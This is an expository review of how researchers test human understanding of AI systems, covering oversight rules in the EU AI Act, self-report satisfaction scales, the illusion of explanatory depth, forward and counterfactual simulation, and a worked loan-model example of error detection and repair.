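# Simulation and error-detection tests of human understanding of AI

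## What understanding enough to correct an AI system requires

Researchers who study human understanding of AI systems want to know whether a person can work out what a system does, tell when it has gone wrong, and correct it. Most of this work belongs to explainable AI, a field that develops and tests ways to make a system's outputs understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. In a typical experiment, participants see some of a model's inputs and outputs, often with an explanation of each output. They then complete a task that the experimenters can score, such as rating how well they understood the model, predicting its next output, or looking for deliberately added errors.

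The choice of test matters outside the laboratory because lawmakers want people to oversee AI systems that make sensitive decisions. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission page, text as of 27 July 2026) requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, detect and address anomalies, interpret its outputs correctly, override or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

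*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check whether an overseer meets this standard. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained on the system's limits and that a stop button exists. The second is an empirical test in which the overseer monitors the system for a set period and is scored on whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. The checklist is cheap, but an overseer who would never catch an error can pass it. Only the empirical test requires the overseer to show understanding, but it takes money and expertise in user studies, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it when the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues favor some combination of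 the two.

Understanding is only part of what an overseer needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) names causal power, self-control and epistemic access as conditions of effective oversight. A stop button gives the overseer causal power, and epistemic access is the knowledge that lets the overseer make an informed decision about pressing it.

### The terms

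In this literature, an *explanation* is anything that helps a person understand an output, such as highlighted words, the coefficients of a formula, a written rationale, or a reasoning trace. A *feature attribution* is an explanation that scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For images, it is usually shown as a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

Explanations can misdescribe the model. *Faithfulness*, which some authors call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that many explanation methods approximate a complex model with something simpler and can disagree with one another, so users get explanations whose correctness they cannot verify. A faithful explanation also doesn't guarantee that the model is good.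 If the model has picked up a spurious pattern, a faithful explanation will describe that pattern accurately even though it is wrong about the task.

A *self-report* is a participant's own rating of their understanding, their satisfaction or an explanation's helpfulness. Such ratings often suggest more understanding than people can demonstrate. *Forward simulation* means predicting what a model will output for a given input, and a model's *simulatability* is the degree to which people can do this. *Counterfactual simulation* means predicting what a model will output for a changed version of an input whose original output the person already knows. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use this last term mainly for the reverse task, in which participants say what would have to change for the model to give some desired output.

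*Error detection* is judging that a particular output is wrong, or that the model has a fault. Experimenters need to know the right answer to score these judgements, so they often use *planted errors*, which are wrong outputs or faults they created or selected themselves. *Repair* is a change that removes the error.

### What the model outputs and what it should output

A model is wrong on an input *x* when its output, *m(x)*, differs from the right output, *y(x)*. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) build a theory on this distinction in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, where they write *g* for the model and *f* for the truth. They reviewed 32 studies with human participants and found that every quantitative measure of behaviour assessed how well participants understood the right answer, the model's answer, or whether the two differ.

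A person has an estimate of each function, *m̂(x)* and *ŷ(x)*. A simulation test compares *m̂(x)* with *m(x)* and does not use *y(x)*. Doshi-Velez and Kim state that participants must simulate the model's output "regardless of the true output".

To detect an error, a person must judge that the model's output *m(x)* differs from the correct output *y(x)*. Many detection tests show the person *m(x)*, so they only have to supply *ŷ(x)*, their own estimate of the correct output. If the output is yes-or-no, their verdict is correct exactly when *ŷ(x) = y(x)*. Someone who knows the task can therefore catch a wrong output without knowing how the model produced it.

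Repair requires more, because the person has to replace *m* with some *m′* for which *m′(x) = y(x)* on the failing input, without introducing errors on inputs that *m* handled correctly. The person needs to know *y* to determine the right output and something about *m* to choose what to change. Overriding a single decision does less, since it leaves *m* unchanged and the next similar case gets the same wrong output. Chen and colleagues have no separate category for repair in their scheme. They classify an experiment in which participants chose features to remove from a model as a coarse measure of how well people know *m*. That seems a poor fit, because choosing well also depends on knowing which features should not matter.

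A high score can also mislead. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time. An expert who knows nothing about the model can score 95% on forward simulation by giving the right answer every time. A novice who accepts every output makes the correct accept-or-reject judgement 95% of the time but catches no errors. To distinguish these people from someone who understands the model, a test needs many cases where the model's output *m(x)* differs from the correct answer *y(x)*. Baer and colleagues deliberately used a simulated AI that always classified correctly, so that they could isolate the effect of explanation quality on prediction. Their accuracy scores therefore don't show whether participants would have noticed a mistake.

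### A loan model that ignores debt

Suppose a bank uses a model that approves every applicant with an income above 40,000 and refuses everyone else, regardless of debt. Suppose also that the right policy is to approve applicants who have at least 30,000 left after their yearly debt payments. The last column of the table shows an attempted repair.

| Applicant | Income | Yearly debt payments | Model's decision, *m(x)* | Right decision, *y(x)* | Decision with the threshold at 50,000 |
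|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 5,000 | approve | approve | approve |
| B | 48,000 | 26,000 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| C | 36,000 | 0 | refuse | approve | refuse |
| D | 25,000 | 4,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| E | 45,000 | 0 | approve | approve | refuse |

A clerk at the bank knows the income rule but nothing about lending, and he predicts all five decisions correctly. When asked whether the approval of B is sound, he sees that 48,000 exceeds 40,000 and says yes. He has checked that the model followed its rule, but not whether B can repay.

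A banker who has never seen the rule looks at the same approval, notices the 26,000 in debt payments and objects. She also objects to the refusal of C. That is both errors and no false alarms. But if she has to predict the decisions before seeing them, she assumes that the model lends as she would, and gets three out of five. She goes wrong on B and C, the very cases where the model does. (Experimenters have tested real people on both skills, using models that price apartments.)

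The banker can override the decision on B or change the model. If she wants to change the model and only knows that it approved someone it should have refused, she may make lending stricter by raising the threshold to 50,000. B then gets the right decision, but the decision on C is still wrong, and E, who has no debt, is now wrongly refused. The model still makes two errors, as it did before the change.

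Subtracting debt payments from income before comparing the result with 30,000 corrects the model. To find this correction, someone has to know that debt affects repayment and that the model leaves it out. A counterfactual question can reveal the second fact, such as what the model will do if A's debt payments rise from 5,000 to 40,000. The clerk correctly predicts that it will still approve, while the banker expects a refusal. When she sees the approval, she finds the fault. The clerk already knew that the model leaves out debt, but he has no reason to see this as a fault.

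### What an explanation can add

Suppose the bank now supplies a faithful feature attribution, which gives income all the weight and debt none. This should help the banker a good deal, because she already knows that the two decisions are wrong and can now see that the model ignores debt, but it doesn't help the clerk.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. An explanation computed from the model alone can help people predict an unseen output. Once they see the output, the explanation cannot help them judge what the right answer is, or whether the model erred, unless they have some knowledge of the task. This is because the explanation is a function of *m*, so it gives someone who already has *x* and *m* no further information about *y*. They illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic without knowing any human language. The alien can learn from a highlight on "basketball"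 that the model links this string of symbols to the sports category, but not whether the link is correct.

The proofs cover only single cases, not a person's grasp of the whole model. They also describe the most a rational reader could extract, so actual readers may do worse. The paper's user study gives indirect support, because participants agreed with the model more often when the experimenters removed the cues that would engage their intuitions about the task.

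Putting information about *y* into the explanation is a way around this result. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how accurate the model is when a particular feature drives its output. If the bank told the clerk that many approved applicants with large debts had defaulted, he would have grounds to question B's approval without needing a banker's expertise. But the bank must already have measured those errors, and often it can't have measured them all. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for interpretability to this kind of gap, because developers cannot list every situation in which a system for a complex task may fail, or every confound that might make a credit scoring system discriminatory.

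### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed the classification of evaluation methods that much of the field still uses. In *application-grounded* evaluation, people who do the job perform the real task or a shortened form of it. For the loan model, loan officers would review actual applications, and the experimenters would count how many bad approvals the officers stop. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring how much an explanation written by another human helps with the same task.

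*Human-grounded* evaluation tests real people on a simplified task, so volunteers need no special training. Examples include forward simulation and asking people to choose the better of two explanations. *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no participants. Researchers instead measure a formal property that stands in for interpretability, such as how few variables the model uses. The loan model would score very well on that measure because it has only one variable and one threshold. The paper describes functionally grounded evaluation as most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model in question.

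*A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, the first version of Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), closes by advising that the type of evaluation should match the claim. For claims about correction, this advice needs an addition, because the taxonomy sorts tests by how realistic the people and tasks are, and a realistic test can still leave out *y(x)*. For example, experienced bankers who predict the model's decisions on real applications are doing a simulation task, while volunteers who look for planted errors in a toy model are doing at least some of what an overseer has to do.

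### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith and colleagues, whose account Baer and colleagues adopt, treat understanding as a set of abilities rather than a single quantity: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting outputs, intervening on the system, explaining it, and designing such a system. No single ability is the whole of understanding. The later ones tend to be more demanding, but people need not acquire them in order. The clerk, for example, can explain the loan model completely but cannot assess its decisions.

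The account can become too permissive when applied. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for self-explaining systems, adapts it to say that a person understands something if and only if they have "one or several" of the relevant abilities. By that standard, the clerk and the banker both understand the loan model. Oversight requires specifying which abilities count, and these vary with the job. A rejected applicant who wants to appeal needs different abilities from the developer who has to change the code.

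A second worry is that people may display an ability without the understanding it should indicate. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes this point about simulatability using John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. Baer and colleagues may have found a mild case of this. Among participants who saw fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions, but only 12 of them could name the pattern behind those decisions. Nine named a wrong pattern and two named none. Some of these 11 may have known more than they wrote down, because the pattern was a peak or valley in an abstract curve, which is hard to put into words.

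*Correction-grade understanding* is a working term, not an established one in the literature, for understanding that lets a person notice that an AI system is wrong, say where or why, and make a change that fixes it. These three parts, notice, locate and fix, resemble an older division in research on interactive software. *Error Recovery Representations in Interactive System Development* (Jambon, 1997) describes the usual division of error correction into detection, explanation and recovery. Jambon treats these as sequential tasks, but with AI systems people can skip a step. The banker who overrides the decision on B has noticed an error and fixed one output without locating the fault. A bank might also divide the parts among its staff. The clerk and the banker could repair the loan model together if he tells her the rule and she tells him why it is a bad one.

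## Self-reported understanding and satisfaction

The easiest way to find out whether people understand an AI system is to ask them. After using the system or reading its explanations, participants fill out a short questionnaire, rating how much they agree with each statement, usually on a five-point or seven-point scale. No answer counts as incorrect, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how the model works or which of its outputs are wrong. Some questionnaires cover the system as a whole. In others, participants rate each explanation, such as how helpful a language model's written reasons were.

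### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a widely used questionnaire from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Participants rate eight statements from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). The statements are that the explanation lets them understand how the tool works, is satisfying, has sufficient detail, seems complete, tells them how to use the tool, is useful to their goals, shows how accurate the tool is, and lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to.

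An experimenter could check several of these claims, for example by asking someone who claims to understand the loan model to state its rule, or someone who claims to know its accuracy to estimate its error rate. None of the eight statements concerns repair. The statement about trust comes closest to correction-grade understanding, because knowing when not to trust a model means telling its wrong outputs from its right ones, but the participant only reports being able to do this. The clerk who knows the loan model's income rule could truthfully agree that he understands how it works. If he also agreed that he could judge when to trust it, he would be mistaken, but his score would still rise.

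A participant who agrees that they understand how a tool works may mean only that they know how to use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people who ask "How does this work?" often want to know how to operate a device, not what happens inside it.

The evidence for the scale's validity is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers to rate each of nine candidate statements as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction, and counted either of the first two ratings as support. The resulting index of agreement ranged from .43 to .60 across groups of raters; the recommended minimum is .50. They dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, because many raters found it confusing. It was the only statement where agreeing meant being dissatisfied, so participants who tend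 to agree with whatever they read now get high scores.

Answers to the different statements were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of .86 (1 is the maximum). Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant by conventional standards. The first average is higher than 40, the maximum possible score on the eight five-point statements in the paper's appendix, so the volunteers probably filled in a longer version.

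Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but Baer and colleagues, who adapted it for their own study, write that it "has not been psychometrically validated". The 2018 evidence supports the claims that researchers consider the statements relevant to satisfaction and that people answer them consistently. However, people who overestimate their understanding on every statement are also consistent, and the validation did not compare the ratings with what the raters could do. Hoffman and colleagues never offered the scale as a test of understanding. They treat users' mental models as something to measure separately, and recommend using more than one method, including prediction tasks. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), adds that a person may feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

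The journal version also leaves out the statement about when to trust the tool, so the scale now has seven- and eight-statement versions. Researchers still use the longer one, for example in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) and in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), where alpha was lower (.746). Two papers that report "explanation satisfaction" may therefore have used different sets of statements, and the shorter set lacks the statement that matters most for catching errors.

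*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings of 30 scenarios for satisfaction and seven other qualities, including completeness, trust and understandability. Scenarios that scored well on one quality usually scored well on most of the others. Good explanations may be good in several ways at once, or people who like an explanation may rate it more highly on everything. Researchers can't tell which from ratings alone, so they need to collect another kind of data from the same people.

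### Ratings alongside predictions and stated rules

Baer and colleagues did this with 200 online participants. Each participant predicted an AI's decisions, described the rule behind them, and rated the explanations.

Participants had to predict whether the AI would assign a curve to Class A or Class B. Each curve was a randomly wandering line to which the researchers had added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) at a random position. The line had natural bumps of about the same size, so participants could not pick out the added peak or valley by eye. A heatmap over the curve highlighted the region that determined the class, but did not show whether to look for a peak or a valley. Participants had to discover that the class depended on the shape of the curve in that region.

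The researchers varied the explanation's correctness by shifting the highlighted region sideways so that it overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one of these levels, and the heatmaps otherwise looked the same. Participants first predicted how the AI would classify 20 curves and learned its answer after each one, then predicted another 20 without feedback. Both classes were equally common, so guessing would give an accuracy of .50. Afterwards, participants wrote down what pattern they thought the AI used and rated five statements adapted from the satisfaction scale.

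| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern | Named a wrong pattern | Named no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Accuracy in the 70% and 55% groups was clearly lower than in the 100% group and close to chance. The difference between the 85% and 100% groups was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 2. The 100% group was split between people who learned to predict well and people who stayed near chance, which its average does not show. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 test curves right.

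Ratings fell much less steeply. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although only 2 of the 48 people in that last group could name the pattern the AI used. That group had also just been through 20 rounds of feedback in which, on average, about half their predictions were wrong. Participants could have claimed to understand the AI without being careless, because a displaced heatmap partly covered an uninformative stretch of the curve, and they could build a coherent account of the AI's decisions around whatever was there.

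Across all participants, the five ratings correlated with one another at .65 to .83, but none correlated with prediction accuracy at more than .24. Someone who found the explanations detailed would probably also say they understood the AI, but neither answer was a good indicator of whether they could predict its decisions.

The rules people stated are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Only 12 of the 23 accurate predictors in the 100% group named the right pattern. In the 85% group, 17 people named the pattern, but only 8 of them correctly predicted at least 80% of the decisions. Some of this mismatch may come from how the answers were coded, since a passing mention of "peaks" could count as correct. Another 23 people across the four groups wrote only about the highlighted areas, not the curve underneath. They may have struggled with the format of the explanation more than with the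 AI's rule.

Within the 100% group, ratings correlated with accuracy at .28 to .43, but within the other three groups the correlations were mostly near zero. This is unsurprising in the 70% and 55% groups, where accuracy varied little because almost everyone performed near chance. That doesn't explain the 85% group, which included some people who predicted well. Still, with about 50 people in a group, a correlation of .28 is barely distinguishable from zero, and Baer and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory.

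They also divided the 100% group at 80% accuracy. Ratings correlated with accuracy at .21 to .33 among the 23 people at or above that level, and at -.15 to .10 among the 28 below it. Both subgroups are small, and splitting people by accuracy tends to weaken any correlation with accuracy, so the difference between them is better treated as a hypothesis. If it holds up, ratings are least informative about people who don't understand the system but think they do, and these are the people an employer would most want to keep from overriding it.

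### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists had documented this kind of overconfidence well before explainable AI became a field. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called it the illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that people think they understand how things work more deeply than they do. In their procedure, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell after participants had to explain the items.

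People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributes this to properties specific to explanatory understanding. For example, people can easily tell whether they can name a country's capital, but it is much less clear what a complete explanation of a zipper would include. People also tend to think they understand a whole system once they can name its main parts. Feature attributions seem likely to encourage this, because they show how much each of a model's inputs counted but not how the inputs combine.

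Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform. A random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet. Red or blue shading showed whether each value had raised or lowered the predicted risk, according to the feature attribution method SHAP.

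Participants rated their understanding on a seven-point scale after each stage. A rating of 1 meant they could name the features, 4 meant they knew which features mattered more, and 7 meant they knew how much each value counted and how the values interacted. A moderator guided 40 participants through the study by video call, and another 107 did it alone online. Only the online participants began with an unshaded table.

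| Stage just completed | Mean rating, moderated | Mean rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring predictions with explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Online participants rated themselves above the middle of the scale before they saw any explanation. Their ratings rose after the explanatory shading appeared, but by then they had also spent more time with the model, and no comparison group spent that time without explanations. Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly in the moderated study but not online, where people spent less time on it (an average of 6.7 minutes, compared with 10.9).

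In six of the eight prediction questions, participants placed a borrower's predicted risk in one of five bands, and in the other two they picked the highest or lowest risk from three borrowers. Moderated participants got 2.85 right on average and online participants 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86. Yet participants' ratings of their own understanding hardly changed after they answered the questions. The ratings fell significantly only when participants saw the model's answers next to their own, when 72 of the 107 online participants lowered theirs. The online average ended lower than it was before participants saw any explanation. So people can do badly on a test of their understanding and not notice until they see the answers, and an overseer who rarely learns how a decision turned out doesn't get that correction.

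When people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. The usual interpretation is that explaining exposes gaps in their knowledge of that thing. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which people who explained one phenomenon reported knowing less about unrelated ones. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, they gave themselves lower ratings on how snow forms. An experimenter therefore can't take the size of the drop as a measure of how little someone knows about a particular model.

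The study by Chromik and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it has test scores to compare with the ratings, but those scores don't correspond exactly to points on the rating scale. Someone who rates themselves 4 claims to know which features matter more than others, and they could be right about that and still choose the wrong risk band. The study shows that people lowered their ratings when they saw how they had done, but it doesn't establish how inflated the first ratings were.

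*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI may make the illusion worse. People may feel that they already know whatever they can easily ask an AI, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they believe the source has great expertise. This is a conjecture about the future, not an experimental finding.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can also read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit, and showed them three kinds of explanation. Participants generally answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer, but when it didn't, they often made up something plausible without realising it. One of the explanations was a curve showing how an applicant's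 score would change as a single feature changed, and participants treated the look of the curve as evidence of how important the feature was.

Something similar could happen with the loan model. Applicant C, who earns 36,000 and has no debts, is refused and receives a feature attribution that gives income all the weight. The attribution is faithful but omits the threshold of 40,000. C might fill that gap by assuming that a raise to 38,000 would be enough, and might then agree that the explanation "seems complete" because of that assumption.

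Xuan and colleagues call these *leaky explanations* because they hide details that people need to interpret them properly. Adding more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably undo the misreadings. The researchers then built a chatbot that tells users what the current explanation can't support and why, before offering another that answers their question. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions for both explanation types tested. Nine interviews are enough to show that people misread explanations in this way, but not how often. The online study measured whether people recognised the limits of an explanation, which is a different skill from finding a fault in the model.

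### The case for asking people anyway

Participants can rate eight statements in a minute or two, and researchers can collect these ratings in a workplace where nobody yet knows which outputs were wrong. Ratings also show whether people find an explanation acceptable, which matters because a faithful explanation is of little use if people find it too tedious to read. In the study by Baer and colleagues, fewer than 35% of participants with fully correct explanations agreed that the explanations seemed complete. Ratings like these can give designers a specific complaint to address, whereas the study's accuracy scores only show that many people failed.

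Overconfidence is worth measuring. Hoffman and colleagues note that curiosity arises when a person recognises a gap in their knowledge. Someone who is sure that they understand a system has less reason to ask more questions or check more outputs. A high self-rating with a low test score is a warning sign of this overconfidence, and detecting it requires both measures.

Ratings are a poor substitute for a test, though. Even with fully correct explanations, the strongest correlation Baer and colleagues found between ratings and accuracy was .43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in accuracy. Relying on that correlation also requires knowing that the explanations are correct, and users can't tell whether they are. The study's heatmaps looked alike at every level of correctness, and the researchers knew which were accurate only because they had constructed the curves and the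 AI's decisions themselves. Real models have no known true explanation to compare against, and the computational measures researchers use instead can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

A user could predict the model's outputs from its explanations and count how often the predictions fail, but this is a forward simulation test rather than self-report. If many predictions fail, either the explanations are wrong or the user is misreading them, and the user can't tell which from the count alone.

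## Predicting a model's output for a new input

Forward simulation is easy to score because experimenters only have to count how often the participant's predictions match the model's outputs. They don't need to know the right answers to the task. Baer and colleagues call the ability to predict an AI's decisions a minimal requirement that explanations should support. That requirement is reasonable, but people can catch a model's errors without being able to predict its decisions, as the banker did with the loan model.

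### Running and scoring the test

In the training phase, participants study some inputs together with the model's outputs, and one group also sees an explanation of each output. In the test phase, they get new inputs without the outputs and say what they think the model will do. *ConSim* (2025) puts an initial phase before these two, in which participants read a description of the task and may see an explanation of the model as a whole. (It also lets language models take the participants' place, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that such simulators can bypass the explanations.)

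People learn from examples even without explanations. Anyone who sees the loan model approve an income of 41,000 and refuse one of 39,000 can guess where the threshold is. To measure what the explanations add, experimenters therefore need a baseline. They can use a control group that studies the same examples without explanations, or they can have the same people make predictions before seeing any explanations. The second method needs fewer participants because each person is compared with themselves, but it also gives them practice at predicting.

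When the output is a category, the score is accuracy, the share of the *n* test inputs on which the participant's prediction matches the model's output:

*A* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*m̂(xᵢ)* = *m(xᵢ)*]

The term in brackets counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When the output is a number, exact matches are rare, so experimenters average the distance between prediction and output instead. This is the mean absolute simulation error, and lower is better:

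*E* = (1/*n*) Σ |*m̂(xᵢ)* − *m(xᵢ)*|

If a model values an apartment at 300,000 and a participant predicts 310,000, the participant's error is 10,000, whatever the apartment is really worth.

Studies measure the gain from explanations by comparing how accurately people predict the model's outputs with them, *A₁*, and without them, *A₀*. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports the difference, *A₁* − *A₀*. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports the ratio, *A₁*/*A₀*, and calls it the explanation's utility. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also uses this ratio. The two measures can rank results differently. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 80% to 90% are both gains of 10 points, but the ratios are 1.20 and 1.13. The ratio's maximum also depends on *A₀*. If people already predict 89% of outputs correctly without explanations,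 perfect prediction with them would give a utility of only 1.12.

### Why a high score can mislead

An explanation can reveal the model's output. In the version of the test Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, participants see each new input together with its explanation. Hase and Bansal point out that this makes the task trivial for many methods. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, so participants can copy the answer. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal explain only the training examples in their forward tests, and participants then predict the outputs for other inputs without explanations. Colin and colleagues do the same.

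Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs from visible feature attributions, drawn as coloured bars pointing towards one label or the other. All the students came to compare the total length of the bars in each colour and pick the label with more. In the main study, with 335 online participants, the researchers inferred each person's strategy by fitting computational models of reasoning to their answers. Leaving aside the 14% whose answers looked random, everyone with visible attributions seemed to be adding up the bars, so their accuracy is mostly evidence that they could add. When the bars were hidden, only 32–65%, depending on the dataset, still worked from remembered attributions, and the rest relied on a few features they had noticed.

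Participants can also answer the question themselves and assume that the model agrees. If a model is right on 90 of 100 two-way questions, someone who knows the subject and nothing about the model scores 90%. In general, if *e* is the model's error rate, accuracy is a weighted average:

*A* = (1 − *e*) × (accuracy where the model is right) + *e* × (accuracy where the model is wrong)

When *e* is 10%, even perfect knowledge of the model's mistakes adds only 10 points to this person's score. If the experimenters choose test inputs so that the model gets half of them wrong, the same knowledge adds 50 points. The table compares five imaginary participants. The third correctly predicts six of the model's ten mistakes, but also predicts a mistake on four of the 90 questions the model gets right.

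| Participant | Accuracy where the model is right | Accuracy where the model is wrong | Score, 90% right outputs | Score, 50% right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject, not the model | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows the subject and something about the model | 96% | 60% | 92% | 78% |
| Knows the model's rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
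| Knows the subject and expects the model to be wrong every time | 0% | 100% | 10% | 50% |

The first and third participants score almost the same on the ordinary test but very differently on the balanced one. The model's mistakes are the informative cases because they are the only ones where knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the model lead to different predictions. Accuracy on mistakes should still be read alongside the other column, since the last participant predicts every mistake correctly by always expecting the model to be wrong. It also doesn't show that the person would recognise a mistake, which the clerk could not do. An experimenter could test this by also asking what the model should have done.

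To balance the test, experimenters need to know the right answers so they can select the model's mistakes, and the model has to make enough mistakes to fill half the test. Participants also need to know that the sample is unusual, and Hase and Bansal checked that theirs understood this.

The alternative is to make subject knowledge useless, as Baer and colleagues did with their abstract curves. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Bin Rawshan and colleagues took a related approach with a model that sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous. They told participants in their interview study only that the categories were "Type 1" and "Type 2". The model was right 78% of the time, so with the real labels a mushroom expert could have predicted its output about 78% of the time just by giving the correct answer, without learning anything about the model. But such a test can't show how experts use explanations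 of a subject they know.

When a model gives one output much more often than the others, people can score well by always guessing that output. If the loan model refused 80% of applicants, someone who said "refuse" every time would score 80%. Testing people on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs doesn't necessarily prevent this, because most of those outputs could still be refusals. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. For the loan model, these would be sound approvals, unsound approvals, sound refusals and unsound refusals. The constant guesser and the banker would then each score 50%.

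### Five explanation methods on text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested people on two small neural networks, typical of the period before large language models. One labelled excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative and was right 81% of the time. The other used personal details from a table to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and was right 83% of the time. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The researchers excluded three participants and tested ten a second time on different material, which gave them 39 complete or partial tests and 2,166 predictions.

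The forward test had four phases. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They had to make a prediction for every input, so a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs could not get an inflated score from those inputs alone.

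In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, once without an explanation of the original output and once with one. The output stayed the same for half of the edits, so always answering "no change" would score 50%.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. Each prediction counts once under its type of data and once under its type of test. An asterisk marks *p* < .05.

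| Method | What the explanation shows | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for five features, from a simple approximation of the model near this input | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output will very probably stay the same | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case, and which features make it similar | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
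| Decision Boundary | A series of edits that flips the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Average accuracy before explanations* | | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

LIME helped with tabular data, and Prototype helped with edited inputs. These two significant results call for some caution, since about one in 20 comparisons would reach *p* < .05 by chance if no method worked. No method produced a clear gain in the forward test, where three of the five changes were negative. But the margins of error run from about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain. Its results are stronger evidence that no method made prediction easy than that the methods were worthless. The figures also combine the model's right and wrong outputs, so they don't show whether LIME made people better at predicting mistakes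 in particular.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations alone. Colin and colleagues object that every participant saw the material first without explanations and then with them, so participants could also have improved through practice. In the forward test, participants had studied the 16 examples twice by the second round. A comparison group that studied them twice without explanations would have shown how much improvement came from practice. Colin and colleagues also argue that showing the correct labels during training serves no purpose and can bias participants.

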